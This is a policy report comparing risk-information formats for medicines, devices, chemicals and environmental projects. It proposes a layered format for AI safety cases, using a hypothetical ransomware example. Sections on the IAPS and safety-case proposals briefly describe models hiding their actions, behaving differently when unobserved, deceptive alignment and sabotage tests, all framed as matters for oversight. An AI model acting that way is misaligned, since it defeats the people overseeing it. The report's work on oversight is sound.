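The rules on risk figures are stricter than anything in the AI laws. EU law defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so MDCG concludes that the summary must put numbers on risks. Each number should cover a stated period, such as the ten years after implantation, or be given as a rate, such as events per 100 patient-years. If a manufacturer follows 200 patients for five years (1,000 patient-years) and 10 of their implants break, the rate is one break per 100 patient-years. If that rate stays constant, a patient has about a 1% chance of a break in one year but nearly 10% over ten years. A reader who doesn't know the period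 could therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of almost ten. Anthropic doesn't give a period for its "low" and "very low" risk ratings.

The manufacturer should also disclose whether the figures come from a planned follow-up study, published research or incidents that people happened to report. If they come from reported incidents, it has to consider that many incidents go unreported. The summary must cover both favourable and unfavourable results, and can't contain promotional material.

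### Checking the facts without checking the reader

A notified body, an organisation that a government appoints to certify devices, normally checks the summary before it goes into Eudamed. It compares the summary with the technical file and confirms that every required element is present and accurate. For some lower-risk implants, the notified body can publish a draft first and check it later, but the revision history must show this. It checks only one language version, and the manufacturer is responsible for the translations.

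MDCG recommends that manufacturers test the part of the summary written for patients on lay people, but it lets them choose the method and sets no pass mark. Nobody appears to have published a study of how well patients understand the summaries now in use.

Some manufacturers may rely on software instead. Friedrich (2025), in *Writing in plain language for the Summary of Safety and Clinical Preformance*, notes that most programs use the Flesch formulas, and calls testing with lay people essential because of the formulas' limits. The Flesch Reading Ease score depends only on the length of words and sentences:

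206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier text, and ordinary plain English scores between 60 and 70. The sentence "The risk from this model is low" has seven words and eight syllables, so it scores about 103. By this measure it is extremely easy to read, but a shop owner couldn't tell from it how many firms would suffer a loss.

### The plan to drop the patients' part

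In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove the requirement for a section in lay language from the summary. Its *Cost-savings* (2025) explains that manufacturers could write the summary for professionals only. Notified bodies would no longer have to approve each summary separately before publication, though they might review it with the rest of the technical file. Some lower-risk implants and well-established devices would no longer need a summary.

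The paper estimates that drafting and translating one summary costs €42,000 to €70,000, and that a notified body charges €1,200 to €4,000 to check it. Dropping the lay section would save about €13 million in total. The whole reform is supposed to save more than €3 billion a year, so the lay section accounts for less than 0.5% of that.

The European Commission also argues that these summaries partly repeat the instructions for use, especially for diagnostic tests, and that patients would still have access to the information. The argument about repetition is reasonable for a test that comes with its own instructions, but weaker for a hip implant, because the surgeon uses the instructions and the patient may never see them. Patients could still open the professionals' summary, but they would lose the part written for them to understand.

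In *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks legislators to keep the current range of devices and a style that patients can understand. It adds that Eudamed may not be fully functional until 2027. The Commission is therefore proposing to drop the lay section before patients have had much chance to use it, and apparently nobody has measured whether it works.

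Few of the summaries' intended readers took part in the consultation. The Commission counted 427 valid replies to its call for evidence on the reform, including 199 from companies, 61 from business associations, 37 from EU citizens, one from a consumer organisation and 36 from other non-governmental organisations.

The outcome is still open. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, from caleaeuropeana.ro, reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee encourages countries to accept information in languages commonly understood in the medical field, especially for devices meant for professionals. The article doesn't mention the lay section. Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with national governments.

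### Medicine leaflets that must pass a test

The leaflet in a box of medicine is subject to a firmer rule under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines. It must be clear enough for users to act appropriately, with a health professional's help where necessary. Since 2005, it must also reflect the results of consultations with the patients it is for. The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* reports that the European Parliament gave final approval to a wider reform of these laws in November 2026, so some details may change.

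The company writes the leaflet and submits it with the dossier, in the regional module of the Common Technical Document. The regulator that authorises the medicine checks it. The standard template has six headings:

- what the medicine is and what it is used for
- what you need to know before you take it
- how to take it
- possible side effects
- how to store it
- contents of the pack and other information

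The Commission's 2009 readability guideline describes how to test a medicine's leaflet. After a small pilot, an interviewer gives the leaflet to two groups of ten people, who should resemble the medicine's likely users. Participants answer about a dozen questions on the points most important for safe use, such as what to do after missing a dose. They keep the leaflet in front of them so the test doesn't depend on memory. For each question, they find the right passage and explain it in their own words or describe what they would do.

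The leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find the information and 90% of those show that they understand it. Together, these thresholds require 81% of participants to do both, which testers usually apply as at least 16 of the 20 participants for every question. If a passage fails, the company rewrites it and tests again. This test is very close to checking whether a reader of an AI risk report can find the result, restate it correctly and use it.

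Twenty people is a small sample. If only 70% of all users would understand a passage, there is still about a 24% chance that at least 16 of the 20 will understand it. The test is good at catching a passage that half of readers misunderstand, but less reliable for one that three in ten misunderstand. Companies can skip a full test if a leaflet is similar enough to one that has already passed.

Leaflets still have problems after two decades of testing. In a 2017 report to Parliament, the Commission concluded that their language was often too complex and their layout not always user-friendly, particularly for older people and those who read poorly. One reason may be that test participants look for an answer because someone asks them to, while a patient at home has to decide to unfold the leaflet and know what to look for.

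The wording used to describe the likelihood of side effects was a more specific problem. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) asked 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol, how likely two side effects were. Some patients saw the likelihood described only in the official words, and others saw percentages.

| Side effect | Average estimate after reading the word | Average estimate after reading the percentage |
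|---|---|---|
| Constipation, "common" | 34% | 8% |
| Inflammation of the pancreas, "rare" | 18% | 2% |

Officially, "common" means between 1% and 10%, and "rare" means less than 0.1%. Both groups overestimated the rare effect, but those who saw the word overestimated it far more. European leaflets now usually put a count beside the word, such as "may affect up to 1 in 10 people". A vague word can do harm even when it overstates a risk, because a patient who misreads "common" may stop taking a useful drug.

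Doctors and pharmacists have less protection from unclear writing than patients do. They use a separate document, the summary of product characteristics. *The Quality and Reliability of Information in the Summaries of Product Characteristics* notes that neither European nor national law requires companies to check this document's readability before a medicine is registered, and argues that it doesn't meet professionals' needs. The drafters of an AI law might likewise assume that regulators and business customers can understand unclear writing.

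### The drug facts box

User testing shows whether people can follow a leaflet, but not whether a different design would help them choose better. The American researchers Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch studied that question with a one-page table they called a drug facts box. The box describes what the drug is for, who might consider it and who shouldn't take it. It then gives trial results for people who took the drug and people who didn't.

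Their box for the sleeping pill Lunesta, for example, shows that people took 45 minutes to fall asleep on a placebo and 30 on the drug. Readers can see that the drug works and that it saves 15 minutes. The box lists side effects in the same way.

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) tested the drug facts box in two randomised trials, with 231 and 219 American adults. Everyone received advertisements for two real drugs. The control group got the usual page of small print with each advertisement, and the other group got a drug facts box instead of the small print.

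| Question | With the box | With the small print |
|---|---|---|
| Heartburn: recognised that one drug was much more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Heartburn: recognised that side effects were similar | 80% | 38% |
| Heartburn: would choose the better drug if both were free | 68% | 31% |
| Heart disease: correctly stated how much a statin reduces the risk | 72% | 9% |

These differences are very large. In the heart disease trial, 65% of the control group overestimated the statin's benefit at least tenfold. The heartburn drug result matters most for the design of AI reports because it shows that readers used the figures to choose a drug as well as repeat them.

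However, the small print was a weak comparison because it was written to satisfy a legal requirement. The trials don't show that a box would work better than a good leaflet that had passed user testing. Fewer than half of the people contacted returned the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in health than average. Choosing a medicine in real life also involves a doctor and a price.

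In a later trial, Schwartz and Woloshin (2011) tested explanations of how good the evidence was. They asked almost 3,000 people to choose between two cholesterol drugs. Studies had shown that one drug prevented heart attacks, but had shown only that the other lowered cholesterol. Without an explanation, 59% chose the drug that prevented heart attacks. A sentence explaining that lower cholesterol doesn't always lead to fewer heart attacks raised this to 71%. AI capability tests also measure a proxy, and a sentence saying so might help readers too, but nobody seems to have tried it.

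In 2010 Congress told the US government to consider requiring a standard table of benefits and risks for prescription drugs, but the table remained voluntary. It is the only format in this group that the law does not require, although it has the best experimental evidence.

### Safety data sheets and the workers who need them

Chemical suppliers must give business customers a safety data sheet for each hazardous product. In the EU, Article 31 of the 2006 REACH regulation requires this. Each sheet has the same 16 sections, which follow an international system that the United States has also adopted.

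| Sections | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The product and supplier, its hazards, its ingredients |
| 4–6 | First aid, firefighting, spills |
| 7–8 | Handling and storage, exposure limits and protective equipment |
| 9–12 | Physical properties, stability, effects on health, effects on the environment |
| 13–16 | Disposal, transport, legal rules, other information |

The supplier has a "competent person" write the sheet and sends it to the customer free of charge. Employers must give workers access to it. The rules require simple, clear and precise language but don't require anyone to test the sheet on workers, and no authority approves it before use. Inspectors check samples afterwards. In an EU-wide project in 2023, they found faults in about a third of the sheets they examined.

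As in the nuclear reports, the fixed order of a safety data sheet helps people find information. First aid, for example, is always in section 4. But the order doesn't ensure that people understand what they find. Kolp, Sattler and colleagues (1993) tested manufacturing workers in Maryland and found that even those who could read well understood only about 60% of the health and safety information. A 2008 review by Nicol and colleagues found that many sheets were inaccurate or incomplete, and that workers had difficulty with the language. Most of this research predates the current international format, so newer sheets may do better, although headings were not the main difficulty with the older ones.

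The safety data sheet has too many kinds of reader. Section 11 lists the dose that killed half the rats in a study, for toxicologists, and section 8 lists the right gloves, for workers. "Simple language" means something different for each group, but the supplier has to write one document for both. The device summary avoids this problem by separating its two parts with a page break.

Some sections give workers advice they can act on. For gloves, the EU rules require the material, the thickness and how long a chemical takes to get through. A worker can follow "nitrile, 0.4 mm, change after four hours" but not "wear suitable gloves". When an AI developer advises business customers to "apply appropriate safeguards", the advice is as vague as "wear suitable gloves".

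### Living next to a chemical plant

Patients and workers at least use the product, but people who live near a chemical plant, like the shop owner, may never do so. The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 covers sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances. It is named after an Italian town where a plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976.

Article 14 requires some information to be permanently available to the public, including online. For every site, it covers:

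- what the site does and which dangerous substances it holds, in simple terms
- how people will be warned of an accident and what they should do
- when inspectors last visited
- where to get more information

Sites with the largest quantities must add the main types of accident, their possible effects and the measures to control them. The directive requires national governments to ensure that everyone likely to be affected by these sites, including schools and hospitals, receives clear instructions at least every five years without having to ask. In Britain, which kept similar rules after leaving the EU, the site's operator sends the information to homes and businesses in a zone that the authorities define. People can also ask to see the site's full safety report, but if parts are confidential they may get an edited version or a non-technical summary.

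The required items don't include a probability. A neighbour learns that a toxic cloud is possible and that the right response is to go indoors and close the windows, but not whether to expect one every hundred years or every million. This is enough for someone who hears a siren, but not for someone deciding whether to buy a house nearby or oppose an extension of the plant.

The directive also doesn't require a test of whether neighbours remember or understand the instructions, and there is little good evidence that they do. A fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen in September 2019 showed how the system can fail. Lubrizol was one of the larger Seveso sites, so the rules on informing neighbours applied in full. The fire started before 3 a.m., but the prefect, the government's local representative, waited until almost 8 a.m. to sound the sirens. He later said he had feared a panic. If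 officials don't trust people to respond correctly to a siren, the leaflets have failed. A French Senate inquiry in 2020 criticised how the authorities had informed the public before and during the fire.

### Summaries of environmental reports

The developer of a motorway, power station or other large project in the EU must assess its environmental effects before the authorities decide whether to allow it. The Environmental Impact Assessment Directive of 2011, which the EU amended in 2014, requires the resulting report to include a non-technical summary. The summary must cover the project, its likely significant effects, the measures to reduce them and the main alternatives.

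The developer has competent experts prepare the report, and the authority deciding on the project must have enough expertise to examine the report. The public can read it online and has at least 30 days to comment. The directive doesn't set a length or a reading test for the summary.

In *Berkeley v Secretary of State for the Environment* (2000), the British government had approved a new stadium for Fulham Football Club without a formal environmental statement. It argued that the relevant facts were all available somewhere in the planning papers. The House of Lords rejected this argument. Lord Hoffmann held that the public was entitled to a "single and accessible compilation" with a non-technical summary, and shouldn't have to follow a paper trail. By that standard, readers shouldn't have to combine Anthropic's last risk report with every later system card to get the information they need.

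Most research on the quality of environmental reports relies on expert graders. Many use a checklist by Norman Lee and Raymond Colley of the University of Manchester to grade reports from A to F, and the non-technical summary is one item on it. Reviewers have often graded the presentation higher than the prediction of impacts. An expert's grade can't show whether residents would understand a summary, because the expert already knows what it is supposed to mean. But the grades do suggest that a clear summary can make a weak analysis look stronger than it is.

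### Which features go with better understanding

| Document | Writer | Checker | Where readers get it | Test on readers | Evidence that readers understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device summary | Manufacturer | Notified body | Eudamed | Recommended | No published measurement |
| Package leaflet | Drug company | Medicines regulator | In the pack and online | Required | Passes small tests; problems remain for weaker readers |
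| Drug facts box | Researchers, in the trials | No official checker | Not in routine use | Two randomised trials | Strong, against small print |
| Safety data sheet | Supplier | Inspectors, after publication | From the employer | Not required | Workers understood about 60% in an older study |
| Seveso information | Varies by country, often the operator | Public authorities | Online; delivered near larger sites | Not required | Little evidence |
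| Environmental summary | Project developer | Planning or environmental authority | Online, during consultation | Not required | Mostly expert grades |

The evidence is too uneven to rank all six, but it favours a few features. Showing outcomes with and without the product has the strongest support, because the box changed people's choices as well as their knowledge. The statin study, like the climate experiments, supports putting a number next to each frequency word. User testing is sensible and makes companies fix the worst passages, but no trial has compared tested and untested leaflets across a whole market.

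A legal duty to write clearly seems to achieve little alone. Safety data sheets must use simple language, but many workers can't follow them. EU law also requires lay summaries of clinical trials. *Recommended characteristics and processes for writing lay summaries of healthcare evidence* describes official guidance with a template, yet *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* reports that the summaries still vary in quality. A notified body can compare a summary with the technical file, but no official can judge whether it is "clear to the patient" without testing it on readers. A rule that 16 out of 20 readers must correctly answer questions about the text is much easier to enforce.

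How risk information is delivered also affects who reads it. The package leaflet arrives with the medicine, when the patient has a reason to read it. A device summary in an unfinished database reaches only people who know it exists, and probably only after the operation. Under the Seveso rules, people receive information without having to ask for it, but a leaflet that arrives every five years is easy to lose.

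### Where AI is different

Writing these documents requires knowing how a product will be used, and developers of general-purpose AI often don't know. A hip implant has one intended purpose, so its manufacturer knows which harms to list. Customers may use the same AI model to write advertisements, check contracts or run a network, and criminals may use it for ransomware. A leaflet covering every use would be longer than the system cards it was meant to replace.

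The people at risk from an AI model are also harder to identify. A device manufacturer can describe its patients by age and diagnosis, and a chemical plant's operator can map the plant's neighbours, but an AI model could put any firm with a computer at risk. The nearest equivalent to a leaflet for the plant's neighbours might be a notice from an insurer or a trade association, since these already know which firms they serve.

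The lack of past harm data is probably the most serious difference. The Lunesta table needed a trial with a placebo group, and a rate per 100 patient-years needs years of follow-up. AI developers can run attack simulations before release, but they can't randomly assign real criminals to use a model or go without it. After release, police and insurers can count ransomware losses, though they may not know which involved AI. New models also come out every couple of months, so data on one model may arrive only after its replacement is on sale.

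For ransomware these gaps are manageable, because the harm, the population and the baseline are known. The developer would have to label the extra 30 losses as an estimate from tests, just as a device manufacturer should disclose that its figures come from research on other patients. For loss of control, the "with the model" column would have no number. The developer can still test the text on readers, because a user test examines the document, not the product. A test with twenty shop owners could show within a few days whether they took an empty column to mean "no risk" or "nobody knows".

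## What a common format for AI safety cases would contain

Somebody has to decide what goes in a summary before a developer can test it on twenty shop owners. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed common ways to report test results, company practices and safety arguments. Several of these proposals have parts worth reusing, though none would give a shop owner a risk figure.

### Checklists for test results and internal use

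The most detailed checklist is *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), which lists 28 criteria for reporting tests for chemical and biological dangers. A developer should state, for example, how many questions the test had, which version of the model it tested, how well human experts did and what score would have ruled the danger out. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly. The team consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies, and supplies a three-page template.

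*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and no report even partly met the other seven. No report included an example question or specified the results that would have changed its conclusion. All three came out before STREAM, so the comparison tests the checklist but doesn't show whether companies will use it.

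In one of their cases, the choice of test format changed how two models compared. OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier version might hide a difference.

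STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer can score well by clearly describing a bad test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. In the ransomware example, a similar checklist would let specialists examine the attack simulations, but it wouldn't turn their results into an estimate of 130 losses.

A second proposal, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), covers models that staff use inside the company, often before release. It comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and is designed so that one report could meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. The report covers the danger that the model may act against the developer's wishes and the danger that an employee may misuse or steal it. For each danger, the developer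 discusses means, motive and opportunity.

For a misbehaving model, evidence about means includes its scores on programming tests and its ability to hide what it is doing. Evidence about motive comes from experiments that give the model a chance to do something forbidden when it appears to be unobserved. Opportunity depends on which systems the model can reach and who is monitoring it. This structure is useful for assessing loss of control because a developer can fill it in without inventing a probability.

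Delaney and colleagues also want developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out. METR explained such an omission in its assessment of GPT-5, saying that the model's limited abilities made some sabotage tests unnecessary. Much of the proposal formalises what Anthropic and others already publish, but no developer appears to have adopted all of it.

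### The OECD's questionnaire

The proposal with the most users is the voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, runs the framework. Organisations answer 39 open questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how they identify risks and handle incidents.

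*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Several marked multiple questions "not applicable". This freedom in how to answer let firms of very different sizes take part, including three with fewer than ten employees, but made their answers hard to compare. It was also unclear who the reports were for.

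The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that participants asked for structured answers and drop-down menus. In May, the OECD launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework, with a more structured form and different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google and Meta weren't on the list. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next review, which should show whether the new form has made answers easier to compare.

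Even perfectly comparable answers would describe companies rather than models. A business customer might use them to choose a careful supplier, but the shop owner wouldn't learn from them how many firms a particular model is likely to harm.

### Standards for different audiences

IEEE, an international association of engineers, does more to distinguish between readers. Its standard 7001 covers autonomous systems, from care robots to chatbots. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has separate transparency scales for users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The final version kept five levels for each audience, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

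The transparency scales for the public and for certifiers measure different things. The public's scale starts by requiring a system to identify itself as a machine. The certifiers' scale starts by requiring documents on how the designer checked the system, and its higher levels may require the source code. A developer could therefore score well on the certifiers' scale and badly on the public's, and a single transparency score would hide the difference.

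To award a level, an assessor decides whether the required feature is present. This makes the standard practical to apply, but it doesn't involve asking users what they understood. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the standard only with fictional systems.

ISO/IEC 12792, a 2025 standard, is a taxonomy that names and defines the kinds of information people may need about an AI system and relates them to different groups of people. Developers who used it would at least mean the same thing by the same heading. It doesn't include a scale for risk or a test of whether lay readers understand the result.

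### Templates for the argument

The cyberattack template that Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published in 2024 was an early attempt to standardise the argument in a safety case. A developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent them, and argues that because the model fails those tasks, it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. This argument is now mostly obsolete for the strongest models. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities Critical, so it could hardly argue that the model lacks dangerous ones.

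*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises the template for giving evidence for a claim about new kinds of cyberattack without an argument connecting the two. Its own example safety case, written in Goal Structuring Notation, starts from the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under this goal, the case addresses two hazards. One is help with weapons of mass destruction. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in tests while pursuing other aims. The argument for each hazard covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

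The wider scope is an improvement. Aircraft engineers rely on safe decisions throughout the design as well as on test flights. However, the worked case takes its evidence from separate published studies, so it shows how to lay out an argument but doesn't establish that any real system is safe.

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers parts that developers can combine: three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. In a comparative argument, for example, a developer shows that a system is no worse than the one it replaces, which is useful when there is no correct answer to test against. The paper's case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, where the risks are far from catastrophic.

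| Proposal | What it standardises | Main readers | Adopted or tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Details of chemical and biological tests | Outside specialists | Its designers applied it to three reports |
| IAPS standard | Evidence and timing for internal-use reports | Regulators and auditors | No known adoption |
| OECD framework | Questions about company practices | Unclear in the first round | 25 first-round reports; over 50 pledges for version 2.0 |
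| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency for five audiences | Users, the public and three expert groups | Final standard; fictional examples in the draft |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Names for kinds of information | Anyone involved with an AI system | Final standard; no known test on lay readers |
| 2024 cyber template | An argument that a model lacks a capability | Developers and reviewers | Later researchers cite and criticise it |
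| Lee and colleagues | Types of claim, argument and evidence | Developers, regulators and auditors | One case study |
| *Clear, Compelling Arguments* | Nothing fixed; a worked example | Safety specialists | Illustration only |

### Four layers

The format below is new to this report and draws on these proposals and on the documents used for medicines, medical devices and nuclear plants. Nobody has adopted it or tested it as a whole. Like a drug dossier, it puts the shortest document first, followed by the detail.

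| Layer | Content | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Lay summary | One page for each harm, in ordinary sentences | Everyone |
| Results table | The same 11 fields for every harm and every developer, also available as a data file | Everyone |
| Full argument | Claims, reasoning and evidence, in any notation | Everyone, with redactions |
| Confidential annex | Dangerous details and trade secrets | The regulator and the outside reviewer |

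A public log lists what is in the annex and why. The results table is central to the format because the developer writes the summary from it and must defend every entry in the full argument.

| Field | What it contains | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and setting | The exact version, where it runs and for whom | Business customers, to check that their use is covered |
| Harm | Who suffers what, and how to count it | Legislators, to judge whether it is tolerable |
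| Baseline | The yearly number without the model, with its date and source | The public, to see what changes |
| Estimate and interval | The expected number if the safeguards fail | Regulators, to see how much depends on the safeguards |
| Threshold | The limit, who set it and when, and which figure it applies to | Legislators, to decide whether someone else should set it |
| Safeguards | What they are and how well they did in tests | Business customers and users |
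| Residual risk | The expected number with safeguards on, its interval and the chance of passing the limit | The public and regulators |
| Strongest contrary evidence | The finding that most weakens the conclusion, and its effect on the number | Regulators and journalists |
| Outside reviewer | Who it was, who paid, what they saw and whether they agreed | Readers who can't judge the evidence themselves |
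| Decision | What the developer decided, who decided and why | Regulators, and a court if things go wrong |
| Expiry date | When the case lapses, and what would end it sooner | Business customers |

The outside reviewer should write the entry on contrary evidence, so that the developer can't pick an easy objection.

The format also needs a rule for choosing the baseline. Delaney and colleagues think a developer should argue that internal use of a model adds no meaningful risk compared with publicly available systems. That is reasonable for one internal model, but if every developer reported public releases this way, risk could build up unnoticed. Suppose there are 100 ransomware losses to begin with, and three developers release models in turn, each adding 30 more. If each developer includes its predecessors' models in the baseline, all three stay under a limit of 50 extra losses, even though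 total losses rise to 190. To avoid this, all developers should use the same baseline year, and the limit should apply to the total increase since then.

A developer that can't estimate the risk of losing control would enter "not estimated" in the table and give the reason. It would then cite its evidence on means, motive and opportunity, and the reviewer would state how convincing the evidence is.

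### The completed ransomware example

To fill in the table, the hypothetical developer also needs to know what share of attacks its safeguards stop. If they stop two in three, then without them the number of attacks that get through would triple from 600 to 1,800, and extra losses would triple from 30 to 90. The interval for extra losses would go from 5–80 to 15–240.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and setting | Version 2.1, on the developer's own online service |
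| Harm | A small firm in the region pays a ransom or loses at least a day's trade to ransomware |
| Baseline | 100 losses a year per 100,000 firms, from police and insurance records for the year before release |
| Estimate and interval | 190 losses a year if the safeguards fail (90% interval 115 to 340) |
| Threshold | 150 losses a year in total; the developer's board set it before testing; it applies to the central estimate with safeguards on |
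| Safeguards | Refusals and account monitoring, which stopped two in three simulated attacks |
| Residual risk | 130 losses a year (90% interval 105 to 180); about a one in four chance of more than 150 |
| Strongest contrary evidence | Two of the five experts expect twice as many attacks, which would mean 160 losses |
| Outside reviewer | An independent testing firm, on a fixed fee from the developer, with access to the annex; it accepts the figures but finds no argument for taking a one in four chance |
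| Decision | The board approved release on 1 March because the central estimate is below the limit |
| Expiry date | 1 September, or sooner if the model or safeguards change significantly or recorded losses pass 150 |

The lay summary covers the same ground in sentences:

> **Ransomware and our new model: what small firms should know**
>
> Ransomware is software that locks a firm's files until the firm pays. In an ordinary year, 100 of the region's 100,000 small firms suffer a serious ransomware attack. Now that our model is on sale, we expect about 130 firms to suffer one each year, and 99,870 not to. The number attacked will probably be between 105 and 180. We set a limit of 150, and there is about a one in four chance that the number will be higher. We released the model because our best estimate is below the limit. The independent firm that checked our work agreed with the figures, but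 thought we hadn't shown that the risk of exceeding the limit was worth taking. Our figures come from tests and expert opinion, because nobody has yet counted real attacks made with this model. We are least sure how many criminals will use it. If they use it twice as much as we assume, we would expect 160 firms to be attacked. These attacks can hit your firm even if you never use our model. You can protect your files by keeping a recent copy somewhere that isn't connected to your network and checking that you can restore it. This page covers ransomware only. It is valid until 1 September, and our website has the latest version.

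The table has no box for "pass" or "fail" because the interval crosses the limit. A green tick would be correct under the board's rule, but it would hide the one in four chance of exceeding the limit. A regulator who wanted that chance to be no more than one in twenty could use the table to work out what to ask for. The upper end of the interval would have to fall from 180 to 150, which means cutting the most pessimistic figure for extra losses from 80 to 50. If the whole interval shrinks in proportion, the safeguards could let through only 375 attacks instead of 600, so they would need to stop nearly four in five, up from two in three.

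### A public log of what is missing

When a developer removes something from a public document, readers may not know whether it mattered. A redaction log would have an entry for each item removed. California already requires developers to describe their redactions, and the log would put those descriptions in one place. It could categorize them by the grounds for redaction given in *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of California's rules by the law firm ZwillGen.

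For the ransomware model, the log might look like this:

| What is missing | Ground | Who has seen it | Does it affect the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that got past the safeguards, 14 pages | Cybersecurity | Regulator, reviewer | Yes; it supports the figure of 600 attacks |
| How account monitoring spots criminals, 6 pages | Cybersecurity, trade secret | Regulator, reviewer | Yes; the reviewer repeated the test |
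| A finding about another kind of attack, 3 pages | Public safety | Regulator | Not for ransomware; it concerns a different harm |

The last column is the most useful one for a non-expert. It is based on an idea from STREAM, which lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if the developer gives it to an independent body that makes a statement about it in the report. In the log, the reviewer or regulator would confirm each answer in this column.

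Delaney and colleagues recommend a separate confidential annex for insider threats, because describing how a company monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read the report, a danger that older industries never faced. A developer should therefore keep the annex out of training data and away from systems the model can access.

Some log entries would reveal too much even if they were worded in general terms. For those, the regulator could let the developer write only "one item, public safety" and set a date to review the decision.

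### Checking the summary against the argument

Every sentence in the lay summary should correspond to a row in the table, and every row to a claim in the full argument. Lee and colleagues propose software that would help developers build a safety case, a separate tool for regulators to check it, and a registry of approved cases. Such software could easily confirm that a figure such as "130" is the same in the summary, the table and the full argument, and that no field is empty. A person still has to judge whether the wording is fair and whether the summary leaves out unwelcome information.

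The sentence about the one in four chance shows why the tracing matters. It traces back to goal G4 in the ransomware diagram, "the chance of more than 150 losses is acceptably low", which had no support beneath it. The developer has since calculated the chance but hasn't explained why one in four is acceptable, which is the reviewer's complaint in the table. A regulator could require the developer to supply that argument before release.

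Reviewers won't always agree, even with detailed instructions. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, two of them scored most of the tests separately, then all three met to resolve disagreements, a few by majority vote. They also let the companies object before they finished. A similar procedure would suit the lay summary, since judging whether a sentence is misleading is at least as subjective as anything in STREAM.

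Then the developer would test the page on readers, in the way drug companies test leaflets. The regulator should write the questions, so that the developer can't avoid the difficult ones. For example:

- How many more firms does the developer expect to suffer an attack because of the model?
- Could the number go over the developer's limit?
- Did the independent reviewer agree with the decision?
- If your firm doesn't use the model, does any of this affect you?

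A reader who answers "130" to the first question has confused the total with the increase, so the developer should rewrite the sentence. A full test for each new model would be excessive when models come out every couple of months, so the developer could test the standard wording once and repeat the test only when something other than the numbers changes.

### When the model changes

Delaney and colleagues describe a useful procedure for updates to internal models. The developer first considers whether the system poses more risk than anything already released by the developer, for instance because the system is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If it does, and the old safety case no longer holds, the developer sends the regulator an update within 14 days. The developer reports every three months regardless.

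When a new version is released publicly, the new table and summary should come out with the model, because customers and criminals get it immediately. Suppose version 2.2 of the ransomware model writes better code, so that one attack in ten succeeds instead of one in twenty. The 600 attacks would then cause 60 extra losses, bringing the total to 160, and the board could no longer approve the release under its own rule.

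The regular reports are meant to reveal the combined effect of changes that look too small to matter. Six updates that each add four losses would raise the total from 130 to 154, though none alone would seem to justify a new safety case. An expiry date has the same purpose. It matters most when a case relies on what the model can't do, since Delaney and colleagues expect such arguments to weaken fastest as models improve.

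Old versions of a safety case should stay online with a list of changes. A business customer that bought version 2.1 of an AI system needs to know whether the safety case it is reading covers that version. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI test results, includes a question about where readers can find the current authoritative version.

### False comparability

Two tables with the same rows will look comparable even when their numbers rest on different assumptions. Suppose a second developer reports 120 losses, compared with the first developer's 130. Its experts expected 300 attacks to get through, and its tests suggest that one in fifteen of these succeeds, which adds 20 losses. If it had assumed 600 attacks, as the first developer did, it would have reported 40 extra losses and a total of 140, so its model is the more dangerous one despite its lower published figure.

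The format reduces this problem by requiring every developer to use the same harm, counting rule and baseline, but doesn't remove it, because each developer still has to guess the number of attacks. *Evaluation Cards* includes questions about which choices support a fair comparison and how uncertainty affects a ranking, but readers in a hurry will compare the headline figures anyway.

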